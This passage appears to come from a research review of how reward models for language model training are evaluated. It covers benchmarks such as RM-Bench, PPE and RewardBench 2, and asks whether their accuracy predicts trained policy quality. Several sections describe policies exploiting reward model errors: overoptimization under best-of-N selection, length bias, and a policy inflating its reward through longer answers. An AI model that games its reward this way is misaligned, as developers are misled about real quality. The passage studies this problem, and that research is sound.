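| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 70.1 | 62.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort (2025) | – | 80.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 92.8 | 80.0 |
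| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B (2026) | 84.2 | 85.2 |

The gain on RM-Bench is large. On JudgeBench, most of the progress came by early 2025, and the 4.3-point gap between o3-mini and the best Skill-RM result could be due to chance, since it was measured on 350 pairs.

Small differences between years deserve little weight, partly because the test may have changed. The 2024 paper gives the number of RM-Bench's chat prompts as 183 in one place and 129 in another. Its chat scores fit 183 prompts, which give 549 hard comparisons at three per prompt. The leading model's hard accuracy of 33.88% is 186 out of 549, and no count out of 387, the total for 129 prompts, gives that figure. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists 129 chat prompts.

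*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) independently measured the Skywork V2 model's accuracy at 92.3% on RM-Bench and 76.4% on JudgeBench, using 70% of each benchmark's prompts. Always choosing the longer answer scored about 47% on both, so length alone can't explain these results. Familiarity with the benchmarks might explain some of them, because the same model agreed unusually often with RewardBench-style labels that Land and Bikel considered suspect.

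Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose judge in the same experiment, scored 72.6% and 61.5%, little better than GPT-4o two years earlier. But Nandakishore limited its replies to 64 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. The smaller Qwen3-8B changed its choice on 21.9% of items when the order of the answers changed, compared with 0.2% for the reward model.

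## 2024–2026: whether accuracy predicts the results of training

In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues called reward model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the final quality of the chat model. They argued that, everything else being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model. Later researchers tested this by training policies with several reward models and comparing the results. More accurate reward models often produced better policies, but accuracy predicted policy quality only roughly, and in some experiments it didn't predict it at all.

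### Ten reward models that take turns as the standard

Testing the claim with people is expensive, because it requires a separate policy for each reward model and people to compare all the policies. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of people. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference pairs, but reversed a different share of the labels for each one. They then used each model in turn as the standard of true quality and treated the other nine as imperfect reward models, which gave 90 combinations.

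Accuracy in this setting is how often the imperfect model ranks RewardBench's pairs in the same order as the standard. The outcome of interest is policy regret, the quality that a policy loses because its developers trained it with an imperfect reward model. Wen and colleagues estimated it from the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

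J is the average score of a policy's answers under the standard. π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained with the imperfect reward model, and π* is the policy trained directly with the standard. If π₀, π and π* score 1.0, 2.5 and 3.0, the share is (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.0 − 1.0), or 75%.

Higher accuracy went with a larger share. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relationship, was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper also reports 0.48 for what appears to be the same PPO setting, so these figures probably vary a good deal between runs. The 90 combinations come from only ten models, so they are far from independent.

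Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality, and the most accurate reward model often didn't produce the best policy. For PPO, the policy trained with the most accurate model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52; always ranking second would give 0.5.

Reversed labels are only one source of error. Wen and colleagues also compared reward models trained on different portions of the data. Accuracy correlated much more weakly with best-of-N results in this comparison than when they varied the size and type of the underlying language model. In another test, they used public reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to MT-Bench questions, and GPT-4o graded the chosen answers. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores again tended to pick better answers, but there were visible exceptions.

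Accuracy on answers written by the policy's own starting model did not consistently predict the outcome better than accuracy on RewardBench's original answers. The quality of the answers made more difference. For best-of-N, accuracy was most predictive when measured on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one, and for PPO, on pairs of a very good answer and a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so errors near the top of the range matter more.

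### How much of a higher score is real

When a developer selects answers for high scores, some of the increase comes from better answers and some from the reward model's errors. The simplest model of this, which Wen and colleagues use, treats the score as true quality plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. They solved the resulting equations numerically, but the equations simplify to

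$$d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

where a is accuracy on randomly drawn pairs and d is the share of the score increase that reflects true quality.

| Accuracy | Share of the score increase that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

If selection raises the average score by 2 points and the reward model is 70% accurate, true quality rises by about 0.7 points. Under these assumptions, accuracy would completely determine the outcome, and true quality would keep rising with the score, but more slowly.

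The experiments did not consistently fit this picture. When one reward model served as the standard for true quality, quality hardly fell as best-of-N selection became more intense. With another as the standard, quality eventually fell for nearly all the imperfect reward models, although their accuracies were similar. This decline, called overoptimization, requires errors that are not purely random. For example, a reward model may overrate a kind of answer that appears often only under intense selection.

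### Preference Proxy Evaluations: human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of training. They built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), then trained policies and tested them with real users.

The first part of PPE contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes from 6,120 people, who compared answers from 20 well-known models in more than 121 languages. The researchers sampled the comparisons so that each model appeared about equally often, and they removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations. They excluded tie votes when calculating accuracy.

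The second part has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from a single language model. The prompts come from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, coding and instruction-following, so a program can check every answer. The researchers generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. For the accuracy test, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer.

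| Scorer | Votes, all | Votes for the shorter answer | Right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 67.7 | 52.7 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ArenaHard prompt | 67.3 | 52.3 | 68 |
| GPT-4o, AlpacaEval prompt | 67.1 | 50.2 | – |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 55.8 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3 | 45.4 | 59 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 54.7 | 61 |
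| ArmoRM (8B) | 60.6 | 56.8 | 61 |
| Rule based on length alone | 59.8 | 6.1 | 46 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 62.7 | 61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 54.5 | 56 |

GPT-4o beat every trained reward model on the votes, but it led the best of them, Athene-RM-70B, by only 1.1 points. The standard error of each accuracy is about 0.4 points, so the lead is probably real, but the choice of prompt matters about as much. Under the AlpacaEval prompt, GPT-4o's lead shrinks to 0.6 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls behind Athene. Five of the 20 models whose answers people compared were versions of GPT-4, and any bias toward its own family's style could have raised or lowered GPT-4o's score.

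The ranking differs sharply from RewardBench's. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had each led the open models there in 2024, yet both matched fewer votes than a rule based only on length. The third column shows that when people preferred the shorter answer, Nemotron matched their votes more often than any other scorer in the benchmark. Since these voters usually preferred longer answers, this suggests that Nemotron's 59.3% is partly due to its favoring length less than they did.

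### The effect of the judge's prompt

On the pairs with checked answers, changing the prompt lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 68% to 59%, GPT-4o mini's from 63% to 56%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 63% to 59%. Claude came within a point of the best reward model with the first prompt, but with the second it scored below most of the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested.

Nearly all of Claude's loss of accuracy came from subjects in which the judge can work out the answer itself. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 63% in mathematics and from 81% to 66% in general knowledge, but only from 54% to 52% in coding and from 58% to 57% in instruction-following. This would fit a prompt that leads the judge to solve the problem before comparing the answers. The effect of the prompt is also relevant to Meta's 2023 test, which reported GPT-4's accuracy for a single short prompt. On human votes,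 which match Meta's test more closely, the prompt made a smaller difference of 0.6 points for GPT-4o, 2.0 for Claude and 3.7 for GPT-4o mini.

Frick and colleagues also used the 32 answers per prompt to test best-of-N selection. They increased the number of answers the reward model could choose from and tracked how often its top choice was right. On the coding problems, many reward models began to choose worse answers as the number grew, because a larger set was more likely to contain an answer that the reward model overrated.

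### Nine reward models and nine policies

To compare these scores with the results of training, Frick and colleagues picked nine well-known reward models that scored highly on RewardBench. They sampled 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and scored all the answers with each reward model. For each prompt, they used the model's highest-scoring answer as the chosen answer and an answer at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one. They then trained nine copies of Llama by direct preference optimization, one on each reward model's set of pairs, and kept everything else the same.

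From 10 to 16 September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pairing. The Arena scores in the table come from a Bradley-Terry model of those votes and have 95% intervals of about ±10 points.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on votes | Right against wrong answers | Arena score of the policy |
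|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 60.6 | 61 | 1189 |
| None (unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 63 | 1173 |
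| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61 | 1172 |

The best policy scored 38 points higher than the unmodified model, which on the usual scale for such ratings means winning about 55% of comparisons. Training with four of the nine reward models, including both former RewardBench leaders, produced policies no better than the unmodified model.

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores better than any other measure they tried, with a correlation of up to 0.77. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted these scores slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.80. They suggest that training exploits any weak area. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

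Measures that average over many pairs predicted the results of training poorly. One of them used each scorer to rank the 20 chatbots and compared that ranking with the one from human votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B almost reproduced the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95, although it was right on only 56.6% of individual votes. Its errors largely cancelled out over thousands of comparisons, but they don't cancel out during training, because the policy learns from each individual choice.

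### How much nine models can show

With nine data points, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared a dozen measures across a dozen domains, so the best result is probably partly due to luck.

The correlation between accuracy on votes and Arena score, calculated from the table, is 0.71, but it drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Four of PPE's authors had also helped to develop Athene. This doesn't invalidate the votes, but it is unfortunate that the finding depends on those two models. In the same table, accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones has a correlation of 0.60 with Arena score, so the data cannot establish that votes are the better predictor.

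Accuracy on votes also had an advantage as a predictor because the test votes, most of the training prompts and the final judgments all came from Chatbot Arena, whose visitors have their own tastes in length and format. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, their link with accuracy on votes weakened slightly, while their link with accuracy on checked answers stayed the same.

The negative correlation with RewardBench calls for similar caution because all nine reward models ranked near the top of that benchmark, and within such a narrow range a few exceptions can reverse the sign. It is still fair to conclude that differences in RewardBench scores among these top models did not predict which would train the better policy. Frick and colleagues also note that direct preference optimization uses a fixed set of answers, which gives the policy less opportunity to find and exploit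 a reward model's errors than reinforcement learning does.

### A perfectly accurate reward model can train slowly

Razin and colleagues trace part of the loose connection between accuracy and training results to reward variance rather than errors. Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores are spread over the answers that the policy is likely to write.

In the following invented example, a policy writes one of four answers to a prompt.

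| Answer | Chance that the policy writes it | True quality | Score from reward model P | Score from reward model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| B | 40% | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| C | 40% | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| D | almost 0% | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

P ranks all six possible pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Q puts C above B, so it gets five of six right, or 83%.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each answer, and a higher number makes that answer more probable. Training then changes an answer's number in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its score and the average score:

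$$\text{push on } y = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

The average score is 0.508 under P, so answer A gets a push of 0.20 × 0.012, or 0.0024. Under Q the average is 0.24, so A gets a push of 0.20 × 0.76, or 0.152. Q, the less accurate reward model, therefore moves the policy towards the best answer about 60 times as fast at the start. Stretching P's scores to cover the same overall range as Q's would hardly help, because nearly all of P's range lies between D and the other answers, and the policy almost never writes D.

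For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove a minimum time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. This minimum grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so it is ten times longer when the variance is 1,000 times smaller. They also prove that the best reward model depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to the answers one policy tends to write but nearly equal scores to those of another.

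The researchers tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the measure of true quality. Five of the six reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own answers. The sixth was ArmoRM with the gaps between its scores compressed and their order unchanged. They put all scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
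|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, gaps compressed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM, unchanged | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes over the training prompts), one of the less accurate models raised true quality faster than ArmoRM. With longer training the order can change, because a policy trained with a less accurate reward model stops improving sooner and may get worse.

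After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and a negative correlation with accuracy alone. The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models because one of the six models was built to be perfectly accurate but slow to train with, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge.

High variance does not guarantee good training results either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score (65.4) had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in true quality. The best of the four models depended on the policy being trained.

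The training algorithm also affects how much variance matters. GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, divides the scores of each prompt's sampled answers by their standard deviation, which should enlarge small gaps. The main experiments used RLOO, which lacks this step. For best-of-N selection, which depends only on the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Errors that do no harm

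Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, April 2026) sorts a reward model's errors by their effect on training. Razin is a co-author, and the paper follows the same approach.

Some errors are harmful because the reward model gives a bad answer the top score and the policy learns to produce it. Other errors hardly affect training, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes. The same usually holds for an answer that scores below the policy's current average, since training already makes such answers less likely.

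An error in the reward model can even help training. In an example from Shang and colleagues, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one is worth 0.8, and many bad ones are worth −1. If the policy starts with a 1% chance of writing the best answer and a 20% chance of writing the mediocre one, the average reward is −0.62. By the formula above, the push on the best answer is 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, and the push on the mediocre answer is 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer and can get stuck there for a very long time. If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer −1, its push becomes slightly negative, and the policy moves directly towards the best answer.

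Shang and colleagues found a similar problem in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to follow two instructions at once. For example, one instruction might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one. The model could learn both if it was rewarded only for answers that satisfied both.

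These ideas suggest a modified measure, harm-aware accuracy. For a pair of answers, it counts the ranking as acceptable if

$$r(x, y_r) < \max\big\{\,r(x, y_c),\ \bar{r}(x)\,\big\}$$

where r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's own answers to the prompt. If the chosen answer scores 0.1, the rejected one 0.3 and the policy's answers average 0.5, ordinary accuracy records an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't. The measure has to be recalculated for every policy, which is cheap compared with training one.

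Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and again used ArmoRM as the measure of true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it lost less of the possible improvement. But no version of accuracy had a correlation with the gains as high as 0.4, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with no relationship. The advantage over ordinary accuracy supports the theory, but harm-aware accuracy is not yet a reliable way to choose a reward model.

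### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

When a scorer writes an explanation before its verdict, researchers can check the reasons as well as the result. Lai, Huang and colleagues compared two such scorers in *R-Align* (February 2026). Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model, and RRM-32B is a larger model trained specifically to judge answers. They were almost equally accurate, scoring 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's votes.

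The researchers then used each scorer to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The policy received a reward of +1 if the scorer preferred its answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests of reasoning, coding and conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to correct verdicts reached for bad reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge compares a sympathetic answer with a cold one. The judge picks the sympathetic answer, but explains that its bulleted list is easier to scan. The verdict matches the label, yet a policy trained with this judge could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

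Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and judged whether the scorer's reasons matched it. On HelpSteer3, the reasons did not match in 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM-32B's. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. Qwen3-14B gave the right verdict on 74.1% of pairs, and its reasons matched in 60% of those, so its fidelity score is 44.5%. RRM-32B's is 30.6%.

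They also trained two versions of new reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. One version was rewarded for every correct verdict. The other, called R-Align, was rewarded for a correct verdict only when the reasons matched too. The last column below gives the policy's average score on eight outside tests, which was 53.9 before training.

| Scorer used in training | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Fidelity score | Average of the trained policy |
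|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

With RRM-32B included, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with the policies' results at 0.37, while the fidelity score correlated at 0.95. The contrast was similar on RewardBench 2 and PPE's votes, where the correlations for accuracy were only 0.38 and 0.22.

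This difference depends mostly on RRM-32B. For the six scorers in the table, the correlation with the final average is 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. On PPE's votes, leaving out RRM-32B raises the correlation for accuracy from 0.22 to 0.65. The failed run with RRM-32B is good evidence that scorers with equal accuracy can differ in an important way, but seven models are too few to establish how well fidelity predicts results in general.

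The measure also relies on Gemini 3 Pro both to write the reference reasons and to check whether a scorer's reasons match them. People agreed well with Gemini's verdicts in a sample of 53. A scorer that reasons like Gemini may still have an advantage, and a pair can have more than one good reason for its label.

That objection does not apply to the training results, because the outside tests did not use the fidelity score. Rewarding good reasons produced the best policy at both sizes. Rewarding only correct verdicts raised the 8B scorer's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with that scorer did slightly worse than the one trained with the original Qwen3-8B.

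### Screening out poor reward models

At NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used RewardBench to choose a reward model for their own language models. They report in *Nemotron-Cascade* that reward models with low scores typically led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring model did not necessarily lead to the best policy. They suggest that scores above 90 are so close to the maximum that further gains mean little.

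A narrow range of scores could also explain some of the weak correlations in other experiments. Lai and colleagues' scorers had accuracies within four points of one another on HelpSteer3, and Frick and colleagues chose their nine reward models from the upper ranks of RewardBench. But a narrow range can't explain all of the weak correlations, because Shang and colleagues still found them after deliberately choosing reward models with widely different scores on RewardBench 2.

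Wang and colleagues also compared reward models of four sizes, all built on Qwen2.5 and trained on preference data. The models' RewardBench scores rose from 92.0 at 7B parameters to 95.2 at 72B. Training with the 72B model produced the best policy on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, when the scoring corrected for style. The policy trained with the 7B model lost much of its apparent improvement under that correction, because it had raised its reward partly by writing longer answers. It scored about 3 points lower than the 72B model's policy on a mathematics competition test.

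A score of 92.0 did little to reveal that problem. The training method also had a large effect. With the 7B reward model, training reached its best result at step 350 and then collapsed. Limiting extreme rewards and changing how the loss averaged over long answers moved the best result to step 950 and raised the ArenaHard score from 46.6 to 50.8, even though the reward model and its accuracy were the same. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without these measures.

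## 2025–2026: RewardBench 2 and how general and trained models compare

In June 2025 Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. A trained reward model with 8 billion parameters scored higher on it than every other model they tested, including the general-purpose ones. But on several newer tests that use images or legal questions, current general-purpose models have done better than most trained reward models.

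### How Ai2 built RewardBench 2

Most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from existing tests of language models. If a developer later measures a policy on those same tests, its score may match the reward model's score only because the prompts are shared. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are therefore unreleased questions that real users typed to a chatbot, collected with their consent by the WildChat project. Malik and colleagues also checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used tests, and cut the initial set from about 3,000 prompts to 1,865.

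In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers | How the researchers fixed the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a stated rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked the rule |
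| Math | 183 | The result is wrong | Majority vote over many solutions, then a check of every item by hand |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where a model should decline | GPT-4o applied written criteria, and people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | The researchers altered the prompt to produce the wrong answers |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other answers are right | The researchers wrote the items, with help from AI models |

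Factuality has the weakest labels, because an error that both language models miss stays in the test. About 30% of the items were removed because the two models disagreed on them. Slightly more than half of the Factuality items use errors that a model was told to make, which reward models detected more easily than natural mistakes.

For precise instruction following, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. If they came from different models, a poor answer that follows the rule could be compared with a much better one that breaks it, and it would be unclear which should score higher.

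The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt.

### A question with several right answers

"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model has no good reason to prefer one of them strongly. The Ties domain tests for such arbitrary preferences. Suppose two reward models give these invented scores:

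| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red (right) | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Green (right) | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Violet (right) | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pink (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The Ties score is a weighted combination of two checks. The first is whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and both models pass it. The second is whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread between the best- and worst-scored right answers. If the gap is measured from the lowest-scored right answer to the highest-scored wrong one, model A has a gap of 2.1 − 1.0 = 1.1 and a spread of 3.0 − 2.1 = 0.9, so it passes. Model B has a gap of only 0.5 and a spread of 3.5, so it fails.

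Ordinary accuracy would not reveal the problem, since B scores the right answer higher in all six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The problem would matter in reinforcement learning, because a policy would gain 0.5 in reward by replacing "brown" with "violet" but 3.5 by replacing "violet" with "red", and so would learn mainly to answer "red".

### Where training for the task paid

| Scorer | Kind | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
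|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
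| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 | 75.4 |

Skywork's average score is about three standard errors above Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini led by 12 points on Math, also about three standard errors, and trailed by 18 on Focus. The 4-point gap on precise instructions could easily be due to chance, since that subset has only 160 prompts.

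Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models, and the results help explain the split. They built some of them on the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, and changed only the preference data. Replacing Ai2's data with Skywork's earlier dataset raised the best Focus score from 71.3% to 93.7%, but lowered Factuality from 74.3% to 62.9% and barely changed Math, which went from 62.3% to 60.7%. Changing the underlying model made more difference to Math. With both datasets combined, the best reward model built on Tülu 3 scored 57.9% on Math, while one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6%, more than a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

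A model can learn from preference data what to reward, such as staying on the question or declining a dangerous request. Preference data improves the ability to check a calculation much less, since that ability comes mostly from the underlying language model. Training for the task should therefore help most where a capable judge could see the difference between two answers but wouldn't give it the weight reflected in the labels.

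Some of Skywork's advantage may have other causes. The wrong answers in Focus all come from one recipe, which a reward model could learn to recognise. General-model providers' safety filters may have blocked some safety items. Judges that rated each answer from 1 to 10 often gave several answers the same rating, and a two-way tie for first place earned only half a point. In the 2026 label audit, which included RewardBench 2, this Skywork model agreed unusually often with labels that were probably wrong.

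An October 2026 rerun supports the published score. Nandakishore tested the model without the Ties domain and measured 87.6%, compared with 89.2% when the published scores for the other five domains are weighted by number of prompts. In the same test, the general-purpose Qwen3-32B scored 73.2% with almost no room to reason.

### How Skywork labelled 26 million pairs

The trained model that beat Gemini owes much of its training to general-purpose models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how the company gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million of them. It processed roughly the first million in eight rounds:

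1. Language models described each pair: the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, and what a good answer needed.
2. Annotators labelled a small "gold" set. They could use search engines and consult language models, but could not leave the decision to them.
3. Skywork trained a reward model on "silver" labels, which language models had supplied, and tested it on the gold set.
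4. The researchers then looked for new pairs similar to those that the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about.
5. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt. The researchers combined the verdicts and started the next round.

In the fourth step, the search returned up to eight similar pairs if the reward model gave the human choice a probability p of 50% or less. Otherwise it returned up to 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is at most four at 60% and one at 95%.

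The second stage covered all the remaining pairs and involved no people. If the reward model was already confident in a pair's label, the pair stayed in the dataset unchanged. Language models and the reward model handled the rest. Skywork had put every pair with an original human label into the first stage, so no person labeled about 25 million of the 26 million pairs.

The method transfers the judgment of large models, guided by a small amount of human labelling, to much smaller ones. The smallest reward model in the series, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9% over seven benchmarks, about the same as GPT-4o's 70.4%. The version built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3%. All the models in the series use the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Among older reward models derived from Gemma 2 27B, those with modified losses did no better on average than the plain version, so the gains probably came from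 the data.

### Better selection, but not better training

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict downstream performance. For best-of-N selection, a version of Tülu 3 generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

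Two choices helped make the correlation that high. The 113 reward models ranged from very poor to very good, and the researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the answers. Stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that which one the reward model picked mattered less.

RewardBench 2 also used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu 3 policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained by direct preference optimization reached 60.3.

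| Reward models used | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu 3, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

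A very low benchmark score did predict a poor policy, but above about 50, higher scores did not lead to better policies. Across the nine runs in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and final policy performance is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6.

More surprisingly, the three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers in best-of-N selection, yet the policies trained with them hardly improved. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the drop. Malik and colleagues did not try reward models from an unrelated family such as Qwen, because a reward model that tokenizes text differently from the policy is hard to connect to it.

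There were only three runs, but the gap of 3 to 6 points is large compared with the 1.2-point spread among the nine good runs, and it persisted with a weaker KL penalty. The cause is unclear, but it may be related to the finding by Razin's group that a reward model can suit one policy and not another. In a separate experiment, reward models also tended to give higher scores to text from the model they were built on. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-ranked reward model to their own model rather than download the finished reward model.

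### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives a 70% chance of being the best, 70% should be. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured this in May 2026 for reward models on RewardBench 2, leaving out Ties. They turned the four scores for a prompt into probabilities with an extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

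$$P(y_i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first answer a probability of 61%. To calculate the expected calibration error, such predictions are grouped by confidence. The error is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and the share of its predictions that were correct, weighted by group size. If a model is right on 80 of 100 predictions made with 90% confidence and on 60 of 100 made with 60% confidence, its error is (0.10 + 0)/2 = 0.05.

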